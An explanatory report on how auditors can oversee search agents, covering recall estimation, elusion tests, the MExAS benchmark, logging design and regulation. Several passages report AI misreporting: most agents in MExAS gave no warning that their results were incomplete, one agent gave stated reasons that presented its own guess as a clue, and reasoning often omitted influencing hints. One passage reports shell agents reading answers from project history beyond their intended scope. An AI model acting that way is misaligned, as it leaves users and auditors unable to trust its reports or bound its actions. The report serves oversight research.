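No published experiment appears to have measured how well auditors explain failures in matched trajectories from lexical and embedding agents. The claim that lexical search makes agents easier to audit has therefore not been tested directly.

Evidence about the tools can't fill this gap, because changing the tool also changes the trajectory. In Li and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4 nano, the shell agent made about twice as many tool calls as the embedding agent. Each shell command may be easier to explain, but the auditor has more of them to examine. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that AI auditors did worse as trajectories grew longer and more complex. However, grep often returns single lines instead of long excerpts, which could leave the auditor with less to read. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

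A fair test would use the same model, harness, documents and questions, and change only the search tool. Researchers could compare ordinary runs, including any difference in their length. They could also create failures with known causes. In the shop's case, the agent could miss the returns policy because it searched for the wrong word, because the policy ranked too low, because the harness cut the results short, or because the agent ignored what it had read. Auditors would then try to identify the cause. They could rerun searches, and some of the runs they checked would be correct. Besides accuracy and time, researchers would need to record how confident the auditors were when they were wrong, since people might trust a tool too readily if it is easier to read.

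## Can anyone tell what a search never found?

Liang and colleagues told their AI auditor that every answer it examined was wrong. Outside such tests, a search can miss documents without anyone noticing a mistake. Li and colleagues' shell agent found only 28% of the gold documents, and nobody could have learned that from its queries, however clear they were. Lawyers had the same problem with keyword search in the 1980s.

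### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, IBM's keyword search system, on just under 40,000 documents that a company was using to defend a large lawsuit. STAIRS was advanced for its time. Searchers could combine words with AND and OR, require two words to appear in the same sentence, and build a thesaurus of related terms.

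The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into queries. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each issue. They read the results and asked for further searches until they stated in writing that the search had reached that level. The team also wrote down the reasons for every change to a query, so an auditor would have had something close to a full trajectory.

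Blair and Maron then estimated what the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of all the unreturned documents would have contained very few relevant ones. Instead, they drew random samples from groups of unreturned documents that seemed likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that the documents weren't search results.

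Across the 40 requests the team scored, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The best search found 78.7% and the worst 2.8%. These figures are upper limits, because the team sampled only part of the remaining documents.

The lawyers could judge the documents they received, and 79% of those were relevant, so they had no reason to be suspicious. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, they averaged 15.2% recall, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

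Much of the loss came from vocabulary mismatch. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and people who might have been to blame preferred the milder words. The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another search, the key phrase was "trap correction", but the researchers found other documents that called it the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", and some by its inventor that used "Roman circle method". Reports of tests in another city used "air truck". The researchers ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching, and they saw no reason to think they had found every name.

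Narrowing a search also lost relevant documents. Some single words returned more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers added more words that each document had to contain. If each of five words appears in 70% of the relevant documents, independently of the others, a query that requires all five will find only 17% of them. Blair and Maron arrive at less than 3% because they also account for the chance that the searcher doesn't think of a word. An agent that pipes one grep filter into another narrows its search in the same way.

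### What the critics disputed

The main criticism came from Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic text search, in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He did not challenge the 20% figure, which he called typical of searches that return mostly relevant documents. He compared it with an evaluation of Medlars, a medical literature service with more than 700,000 documents, where experts had assigned subject terms by hand. Narrow searches there found 19% of the relevant documents, and 80% of what they returned was relevant. Broad searches found 89%, but only 20% of what they returned was relevant. Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron recommended manual indexing without comparing it with keyword search.

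This is a fair objection to blaming keyword search in particular, but it doesn't help the lawyers much. They could have asked for broader searches at any time but didn't, because they thought they already had enough.

The other side in the lawsuit seems to have thought so too. Blair (1996) revealed in *STAIRS Redux* that the case was a $237 million dispute over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. The company had persuaded its opponents that it had better control of the documents, which was one reason they settled just before the study. According to Blair, IBM said its own tests showed recall of 80% to 90%.

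The 20% figure doesn't predict how much today's agents would find, because it comes from one collection and four searchers who had no language model to suggest synonyms. An agent would probably try "incident" and "problem" without being told, but it would be much less likely to guess "Roman circle method". Its log would look just as thorough without that search.

### Writing the search down

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to gather every study on a question. They face the same problem and have strict rules for documenting their searches. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) sets out a 16-item checklist. Authors should name every database they searched, give the date of the last search and the number of records from each source, and include each query "copied and pasted exactly as run". They should also describe any limits they applied and say whether anyone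 reviewed the search.

Readable queries help with completeness on that last item. A colleague who sees *refund OR "money back"* can point out that "reimbursement" is missing, but can't tell from an embedding query which synonyms the model already covers. Even with a readable query, the colleague can only suggest words they know. The checklist also covers whether the authors followed citations or contacted experts, and either method can turn up a study whose wording nobody would have guessed.

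Rethlefsen and colleagues say the checklist is a guide to reporting a search, not to conducting one. A review can therefore follow it fully and still miss many relevant studies. Good documentation is also hard to achieve. They cite research in which only 64% of reviews with a librarian among the authors had a reproducible search.

### Sampling what the search left behind

Lawyers now have a way to estimate what is missing. In a lawsuit, each side must usually hand over its relevant documents, and the other side may doubt that the search for them was good enough. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents that the search did not return. (Lawyers usually add the returned documents that they judged irrelevant.)

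Suppose a company searches 100,000 documents. The search returns 2,000, and reviewers find that 1,500 of these are relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,000 of the other 98,000 documents and find five relevant ones. The elusion rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, so

missed documents ≈ 98,000 × 0.005 = 490

recall ≈ 1,500 / (1,500 + 490) = 75%.

Another sample might easily have contained two or nine relevant documents instead of five. The 95% range for the elusion rate is about 0.16% to 1.16%, which means between 160 and 1,140 missed documents. Recall could be from roughly 57% to 90%. The reviewers would need to read about four times as many documents to halve the width of that range.

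Finding nothing in the sample doesn't prove that the search was complete either. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 guide for lawyers by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends the "rule of three" for such cases. Dividing three by the sample size gives an upper limit for the elusion rate, with 95% confidence. In the example, that limit would be 0.3%, or 294 missed documents, so the company could say that recall was at least 84%.

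The calculation does not depend on how the search worked, so lexical tools have no special advantage here. An operator can run the same test on grep, BM25, embedding search or an agent that uses all three, provided the log shows which documents the search returned. If the agent searched several times, the operator combines the results first, as Blair and Maron did.

### Misleading elusion rates

The elusion rate is the percentage of unreturned documents that are relevant, while recall is the percentage of relevant documents that the search returned. Ahmadia and colleagues say people often mistake an elusion rate of 0.5% for a recall of 99.5%. An elusion rate of 0.5% means only that 99.5% of the unreturned documents are irrelevant.

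The confusion can make a useless search look good. Two sides in a lawsuit might agree to stop searching once the elusion rate falls below 2%. In the example above, about 1,990 of the 100,000 documents are relevant, so a search that returned nothing would have an elusion rate of 1.99% and pass.

A patent dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius raised this problem in 2023. Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents after a set of keyword searches. It then read 2,397 of the emails that the searches had not returned and found two relevant ones. Favro, the court's special master, ruled on the dispute in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. He calculated an elusion rate (the share of the sample that was relevant) of 0.08%. Across the 662,502 remaining documents, that rate implied about 530 missed relevant ones, about ten times as many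 as Deal Genius had handed over. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% range for the number missed is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

Deal Genius had also exported two people's entire mailboxes, including emails from outside the period the court had asked about. Adding irrelevant documents like these lowers the elusion rate without improving recall.

O2COOL then asked for a new query that replaced a search term for infringement with two people's surnames. It returned 28 documents, all of them relevant. Favro thought the sample less reliable because it had included none of the 28. That seems too harsh, because a sample of this size had only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them, and 28 is well within the number of missing documents estimated from it. Sampling gave a fair idea of how many documents the searches had missed, but finding them required a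 better query.

The people who read the sample can also distort the estimate. If the company's reviewers wrongly accept just 1% of the irrelevant documents, they will count about 15 relevant ones instead of five, and the recall estimate will drop from 75% to 51%. Overlooking relevant documents makes recall look too high. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. They recommend that reviewers first judge the sample without knowing how the search classified each document, then look again at any disagreements and keep a log of every judgement they change. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.)

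Elusion tests suit searches with many relevant documents. The shop's agent needs only the returns policy and the notice that excludes sale items. If the shop has 3,000 documents and the search missed the notice, a random sample of 300 would have about a 10% chance of including it. The test also counts all missed documents equally, although one of them may decide the case.

### Agents that must find everything

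*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, November 2026) asked agents for every document that met a condition instead of one short answer. Its ten tasks include finding medical papers that report a particular drug reaction, court passages that cite a particular case (with the citation hidden) and computer programs that a judging system had rejected. The collections range from about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, and between 3.7% and 8.4% of each collection is relevant. Every document has a label, so the team could calculate recall exactly instead of estimating it from a sample.

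GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, where it could hand work to sub-agents running the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. All three could search files and write programs. Each agent did every task ten times, each time on a different random half of the collection. For comparison, a cheap model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document in one half of each collection.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Cost of all ten tasks |
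|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 times | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 times | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 times | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 times | $29 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant. True precision is probably higher than the reported figures, because some relevance labels are wrong. GPT-6.2-Sol rechecked 1,000 documents counted as false matches and marked the label as wrong for 58.5% of them.

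The Codex agents' recall was low because the collections were large, not because the agents had difficulty judging documents. When Zhang and colleagues gave all three agents only 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, each found about 93% of the relevant ones. As the team enlarged the collections from a tenth of the documents to all of them, GPT-6.1-Sol's recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% and GPT-6-Astra's from 84.3% to 53.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

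### Rules or readers

The Codex agents mostly searched with rules. They read a small sample of documents, wrote a program to pick out likely matches, checked some of the results and adjusted the program. In the largest task, the agent had to find every statement that contradicted the passage beside it. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote rules to look for negations, clashing numbers and incompatible actions, and ran them on all 290,956 pairs. It found 17.7% of the contradictions. For 98.9% of the pairs, none of their distinctive text appeared in the results shown to the model.

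An auditor can read every line of a lexical search program and still not know what it missed. In a task about false claims, GPT-6-Astra used a program to select claims for review by looking for words that didn't appear in the evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. Both ratings were in the evidence, so the program didn't select the claim. The miss is easy to explain once someone sees the claim, but reading the program wouldn't reveal that the claim exists. Of the 404 false claims that this run missed, 269 never reached the model.

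Claude Opus 5.5 usually had its sub-agents read the documents. For the contradiction task, it split the collection into 179 parts and had a sub-agent label every pair, which raised recall to 79.7%. It still missed 2,359 contradictions, although sub-agents had seen most of the text of nearly all of them. A search can therefore be incomplete even when the log shows that the agent read everything.

Claude Opus 5.5 also had to decide whether to include 5,161 pairs that its sub-agents had marked as uncertain contradictions. It checked 30, judged about 23 to be real, and included all 5,161. According to the benchmark's labels, only 26.4% were contradictions. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about letting an agent grade its own sample.

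Cost also limits how much an agent can read. For long medical papers, Claude Opus 5.5 went back to filtering by keyword and gave its sub-agents only excerpts. The two approaches used different models and harnesses, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in recall came from the choice to read. It also doesn't show whether lexical or embedding search is more complete, because none of the agents had a ready-made embedding search tool.

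### What the agents admitted

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agents' final messages mentioned that the results might be incomplete.

| Agent | Admitted it | Mentioned only a limit of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, a user who read only the final message would have seen no warning about coverage. In one of the other 16, the agent reported that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". The instructions asked only for a file of answers, so the Codex agents might have reported coverage more often if asked. The agents with the lowest recall also warned least often, so a user can't take the absence of a warning as a sign that the search was thorough.

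An elusion test would have exposed the worst of these searches without any labels. When GPT-6.1-Sol looked for contradictions in the full collection, it missed about 9,600, all among the 287,696 pairs it didn't return. A random sample of 1,000 of those pairs would contain about 33 contradictions. Someone who judged all 1,000 correctly could work out that the agent had found only 13% to 24% of the contradictions.

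## How can search tools be made easier to oversee?

In Zhang, Roth and Wolfson's test, GPT-6.1-Sol rarely warned users that its searches might be incomplete. The harness could have counted the documents the model read and added a warning based on that count. Operators can build in similar aids, most of which work with either lexical or embedding search.

| Measure | What it helps an auditor do | Main cost | Evidence so far |
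|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies of files and indexes | Rerun a search, or look up where a missed document ranked | Storage, and keeping old personal data | Ning and colleagues reconstructed old results from fixed snapshots |
| A record of the text the model received | Tell a failed search from ignored evidence | Storage, and sensitive text in logs | Tamang and colleagues' logs exposed an error in the converted PDF |
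| Match counts and cut-off notices | Explain why a known document was missing | Slower searches | Pi-Serini has cut-off notices, but nobody tested them separately |
| Numbered line ranges | Check a passage against its source | Numbers shift when someone edits the file | READ and Pi-Serini use them, but nobody tested them separately |
| Failed searches kept in the log | See which words the agent tried | A longer log | Sang and colleagues used failed searches to explain later queries |
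| A stated reason for each call | See what the agent says it was looking for | Extra text, which may mislead | Pi-Serini requires reasons, but nobody tested their accuracy |

Sampling is still needed to estimate how many unknown documents a search missed, because none of these measures does that. No published study appears to have tested whether any of them makes auditors faster or more accurate.

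### Saving the files and the model's input

Suppose a customer complains in December about a refund that the shop's agent refused in October. An auditor can rerun the agent's searches only if the shop still has the files as they were in October. Version-control software, which programmers use to keep every past version of a file, can store them cheaply. The harness can also log each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If the saved copy has the same hash, the auditor knows it is the text the agent searched.

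An embedding index takes more space. If the shop's 3,000 documents are split into 30,000 chunks, each with a four-kilobyte vector, every saved copy of the vectors takes about 120 megabytes. At the same rate, a company with half a million documents would need about 20 gigabytes per copy.

Old tickets are harder to keep because they contain customers' personal details, which customers may ask the shop to delete. The shop could keep every version of its policies but delete tickets on a schedule, though auditors then couldn't repeat some searches exactly.

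The auditor also needs the text that the model received at each step, after the harness had shortened or removed old results. Saving every request in full takes a lot of storage because the harness normally sends the history again each time. If 20 tool calls each add 2,000 tokens, the history is 40,000 tokens long, but the 20 requests that follow those calls contain 420,000 tokens in total. A harness can avoid most of this duplication by saving each message once and recording which messages went into each request and how it shortened them.

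Even a detailed log can have gaps. In Pi-Serini, Hsu and colleagues recorded every tool call and the documents it returned. But when a page of results or part of a document is too long, the harness shows the model a shortened version and keeps the full text in a temporary folder only until the session ends. The harness also discards a stored ranking after 32 newer searches, so the agent can't go back to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 31.8 searches per question and probably passed this limit often. An auditor could recreate the lost text because the benchmark's documents don't change, but this may not work for the shop, whose documents do.

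### Showing what a search left out

The *GrepSeek* agent that looked up Citibank's founding limited its search results to eight lines, and the results didn't show how many other lines matched. With a notice such as "8 of 312 lines shown", both the agent and the auditor would have been able to see that there were more. Counting every match takes longer, because the search has to go through the remaining files when it could have stopped at the eighth match.

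Counts are less useful for embedding search, since every chunk gets a score and nothing marks where the matches end. The tool can instead log the results just below the cut-off without showing them to the model. If the model was shown ten chunks and the log holds 50, an auditor can see that the returns policy ranked fourteenth. Pi-Serini's stored BM25 rankings serve the same purpose.

Pi-Serini's document reader returns 200 lines at a time by default. It also reports which lines it returned, how many lines the document has and where to continue reading. The line numbers let an auditor open the same passage, as READ's line ranges do, provided the log also identifies the version of the file.

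Search logs should show whether a search found nothing or didn't run properly. Grep's exit code is 1 when no line matches and 2 when there is an error, such as a misspelled folder name. But if the agent pipes the output to a second command that keeps only the first eight lines, the shell normally reports the second command's exit code, so both cases look like success. The harness can prevent this by saving the exit code and any error message from each command in the pipeline.

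### Asking the agent for its reasons

Pi-Serini's instructions tell the agent to begin every tool call with a specific reason of under 100 words. The reason should concern a clue, a gap in the evidence, a candidate answer or a problem with the ranking. A language model writes its output one token at a time, so a reason written before the query can influence the query, unlike an explanation added later.

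The search for the singer Dani Sylvia shows how stated reasons can help an auditor. One of GPT-5.5's queries combined the name "Vinegar Strokes" with words from the question. The stated reason was that the Crawley clue suggested Vinegar Strokes as a candidate, and that the search would check the interview's wording and the training school. An auditor couldn't tell from the query alone why the agent was considering that name, because the query doesn't mention Crawley.

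Other reasons in the same search are less reliable. GPT-5.5's stated reason for trying Warrington referred to the "town clue Warrington", but the question never mentions Warrington. The model had guessed the town and then called its guess a clue. An auditor who read only the reasons could easily mistake the guess for part of the question.

Some of the reasons Claude Opus 4.7 gave for its queries explain almost nothing. For one query about Renato Paris, the reason was a list of names that largely repeated the query. But the reason for another query is useful to an auditor because it shows that Opus recorded a doubt and didn't act on it. Opus wrote that he might be a different artist, then kept searching for him.

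A stated reason can also be plausible and still leave out what influenced the model. The model produces it in the same way as any other text, and has no guaranteed access to the calculations that led to its choice of words. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the test didn't involve search queries, so we can't infer from these rates how often Pi-Serini's reasons are incomplete.

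More recent evidence points to the same risk. The *GrepSeek* agent dropped an accent from a name without mentioning the change in its reasoning, and Khan and Bhuyan's September 2026 experiment showed that a few matching words could change which source a model cited.

An auditor can test an agent's stated reason for a search by changing what the reason refers to. Suppose the shop's agent writes that it is searching for "30 days" because the marketing page gives that limit. The auditor can remove the page from the earlier results and rerun the agent from that point several times. If it searches for "30 days" as often as it did with the page, the page probably wasn't the cause. This test takes many model calls, so it makes sense only for important decisions.

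A check that takes less work is to flag any name or number in a reason that appears in neither the question nor the earlier results. It would have caught "Warrington" if the name had come from the model's memory. Hsu and colleagues didn't test Pi-Serini without requiring reasons, so the requirement's effect on accuracy is unknown.

### A few tools or a full shell

In Li and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4 nano, a full shell raised accuracy by 12 points over grep and file reading alone. That gain may justify using a shell, but a shell also makes audits harder, and the longer list of commands is only part of the reason.

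With separate search and read tools, the auditor knows what each call can do. A shell command can also change files, download something or start a script that runs a hundred searches but is recorded as a single tool call. An agent with a shell may also look in places nobody meant it to search. In Xue and colleagues' first coding test, some shell agents read the finished fixes in the project's stored history.

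The search company Elastic recommends isolating the shell from other systems and logging every command. Its article *The shell tool is not a silver bullet for context engineering* says that specialised tools are easy to use correctly but can answer only certain queries, while general tools can do more but require more reasoning and are less reliable. It cites a 2026 test by Vercel and Braintrust on support tickets and sales calls, in which agents with database tools made fewer mistakes, used fewer tokens and were faster than agents with only a shell and files. However, Elastic sells a database, and some of the test questions, such as how many open issues mention "security", suit databases.

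An agent with only a few tools can still be accurate, as GPT-5.5 showed by scoring above 80% on BrowseComp-Plus with Pi-Serini's three.

An operator who does want a shell can give the agent a read-only copy of the files, block network access and allow only certain commands. The harness can also count the lines that remain after each part of a pipeline. If the shop's agent searched for "unopened" and then filtered out lines containing "sale", a log entry of "1 line, then 0 lines" would show that the filter had removed the only match.

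Elastic suggests starting with a general tool, using the command logs to find queries that keep recurring or failing, and building a specialised tool for those. This would also help oversight, because routine searches would become easy to check and auditors could spend more time on the remaining shell commands.

### Keeping embeddings and checking the text

The shop doesn't have to give up embedding search to make its agent easier to audit. It can use embeddings to suggest documents and require exact text as evidence for any decision. For the customer with the sealed headphones, the log of such an agent might look like this:

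| Step | Tool call | Recorded result | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text search for "refund" | 300 lines, 25 shown | Find the refund rule |
| 2 | Embedding search for "money back for an unopened item" | Ten chunks shown, with the marketing page first and the returns policy fourth; ranks 11 to 50 logged only | The tickets don't state a rule |
| 3 | Read returns policy, lines 30–55 | 26 of 118 lines shown | Check the current time limit |
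| 4 | Text search for "reimbursement" in policies | Two lines, one in the returns policy and one in the sale notice | Look for exceptions |
| 5 | Read sale notice, lines 1–20 | All 20 lines shown | See whether the exception applies |
| 6 | Look up the order | Delivered 35 days ago, sold at full price | Check the date and price |
| 7 | Automatic quotation check | "unopened goods within 45 days" found at line 42 of the returns policy | None; the harness runs this check |

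The log also records the version of each file. The agent approves the refund and cites line 42.

An auditor may not be able to explain why the marketing page outranked the returns policy in step 2, but the decision doesn't depend on that ranking, because anyone can open the policy and read the rule. The log would still have shown the policy's rank if it had come fourteenth, but if it had come two-hundredth, the auditor would have needed the saved index to find that out.

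The log labels each document with the tool that found it, which is embedding search for the returns policy and text search for the sale notice. These labels don't show that the text search relied on a result from the embedding search. The agent learned the word "reimbursement" by reading the returns policy, so without embedding search it might never have run the text search in step 4.

If the system merges the two rankings, the log should keep a document's rank in each. Reciprocal rank fusion usually gives a document 1 / (60 + *r*) points for rank *r* in each list. A document that comes third in the embedding list and fourteenth in the BM25 list scores

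1/63 + 1/74 ≈ 0.0294.

A document that comes eighth in both rankings also scores about 0.0294. An auditor who saw only the merged scores couldn't tell which document owed its position mainly to the embedding model.

The check in step 7 catches invented quotations and makes the agent return to the source, but it doesn't show that a quotation applies to the case. A quotation from the outdated marketing page would also pass, so the agent needs to know which documents are in force. If neither tool had found the sale notice, the log would not have shown that the notice existed.

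This design takes more work than a single tool because the shop has to maintain an embedding index and the agent makes extra calls to confirm what it finds. Some evidence suggests that the combination improves accuracy. The best agent in *A New Role for Relevance* used embeddings to order documents and grep to search them. In the Vercel and Braintrust test, according to Elastic, the best agent queried a database and then checked the results with grep, though it used more tokens and time. Neither team tested whether the combined searches were easier to audit.

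### What OpenTelemetry asks for

The shop could record these steps in a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines standard ways for software to report what it is doing, so the same monitoring tools can read logs from different systems. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span, and version 1.40 of its conventions added a span for retrieval, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

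The spring 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the retrieval span to name the operation. It also requires the data source and the model in some circumstances, and recommends recording the number of results requested. But the query and the list of returned documents are opt-in, so software leaves them out unless the operator asks for them. The list should give each document's identifier and score, but doesn't have to include its text.

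Recording the arguments and results of other tool calls is opt-in too. A company that follows the defaults could therefore log that its agent used grep but not what the agent searched for. The log would then lack the readable command, which is the main advantage people claim for grep in an audit.

This choice is reasonable because queries and tool arguments may contain sensitive information. An operator can turn the fields on and restrict who may read the logs. The conventions also have an opt-in field for the messages sent to the model, in order. The software may let users shorten or filter these messages, so an auditor who relies on the field needs to know whether anyone has done so. The retrieval span has no standard fields for the total number of matches, a notice that results were cut off, or the version of the files, so the shop would have to add its own.

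These conventions may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release in that repository.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has record-keeping rules for high-risk systems, including AI used in areas such as hiring. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that searched applicants' records to help an employer choose between them probably would.

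*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article doesn't explicitly require an agent to record its queries or results, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

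The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. These systems must at least record when each use started and ended, which reference database they checked, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. They need not record input that produces no match, so an auditor investigating why a system failed to recognise someone might find no record of the image it searched with.

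The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection laws, provide otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so some organisations may have to keep logs longer.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment that, according to the law firm Garrigues, came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

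Detailed technical standards are also unfinished. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, can presume it meets the matching requirements of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft standard on logging for comment in May 2026. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, protecting the logs and deciding how long to keep them. Its only headings on reference databases and input data come under remote biometric identification, and no heading mentions agents' tool calls. The draft's catalogue entry, under its official number *prEN 18229-1*, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. A related international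 standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).
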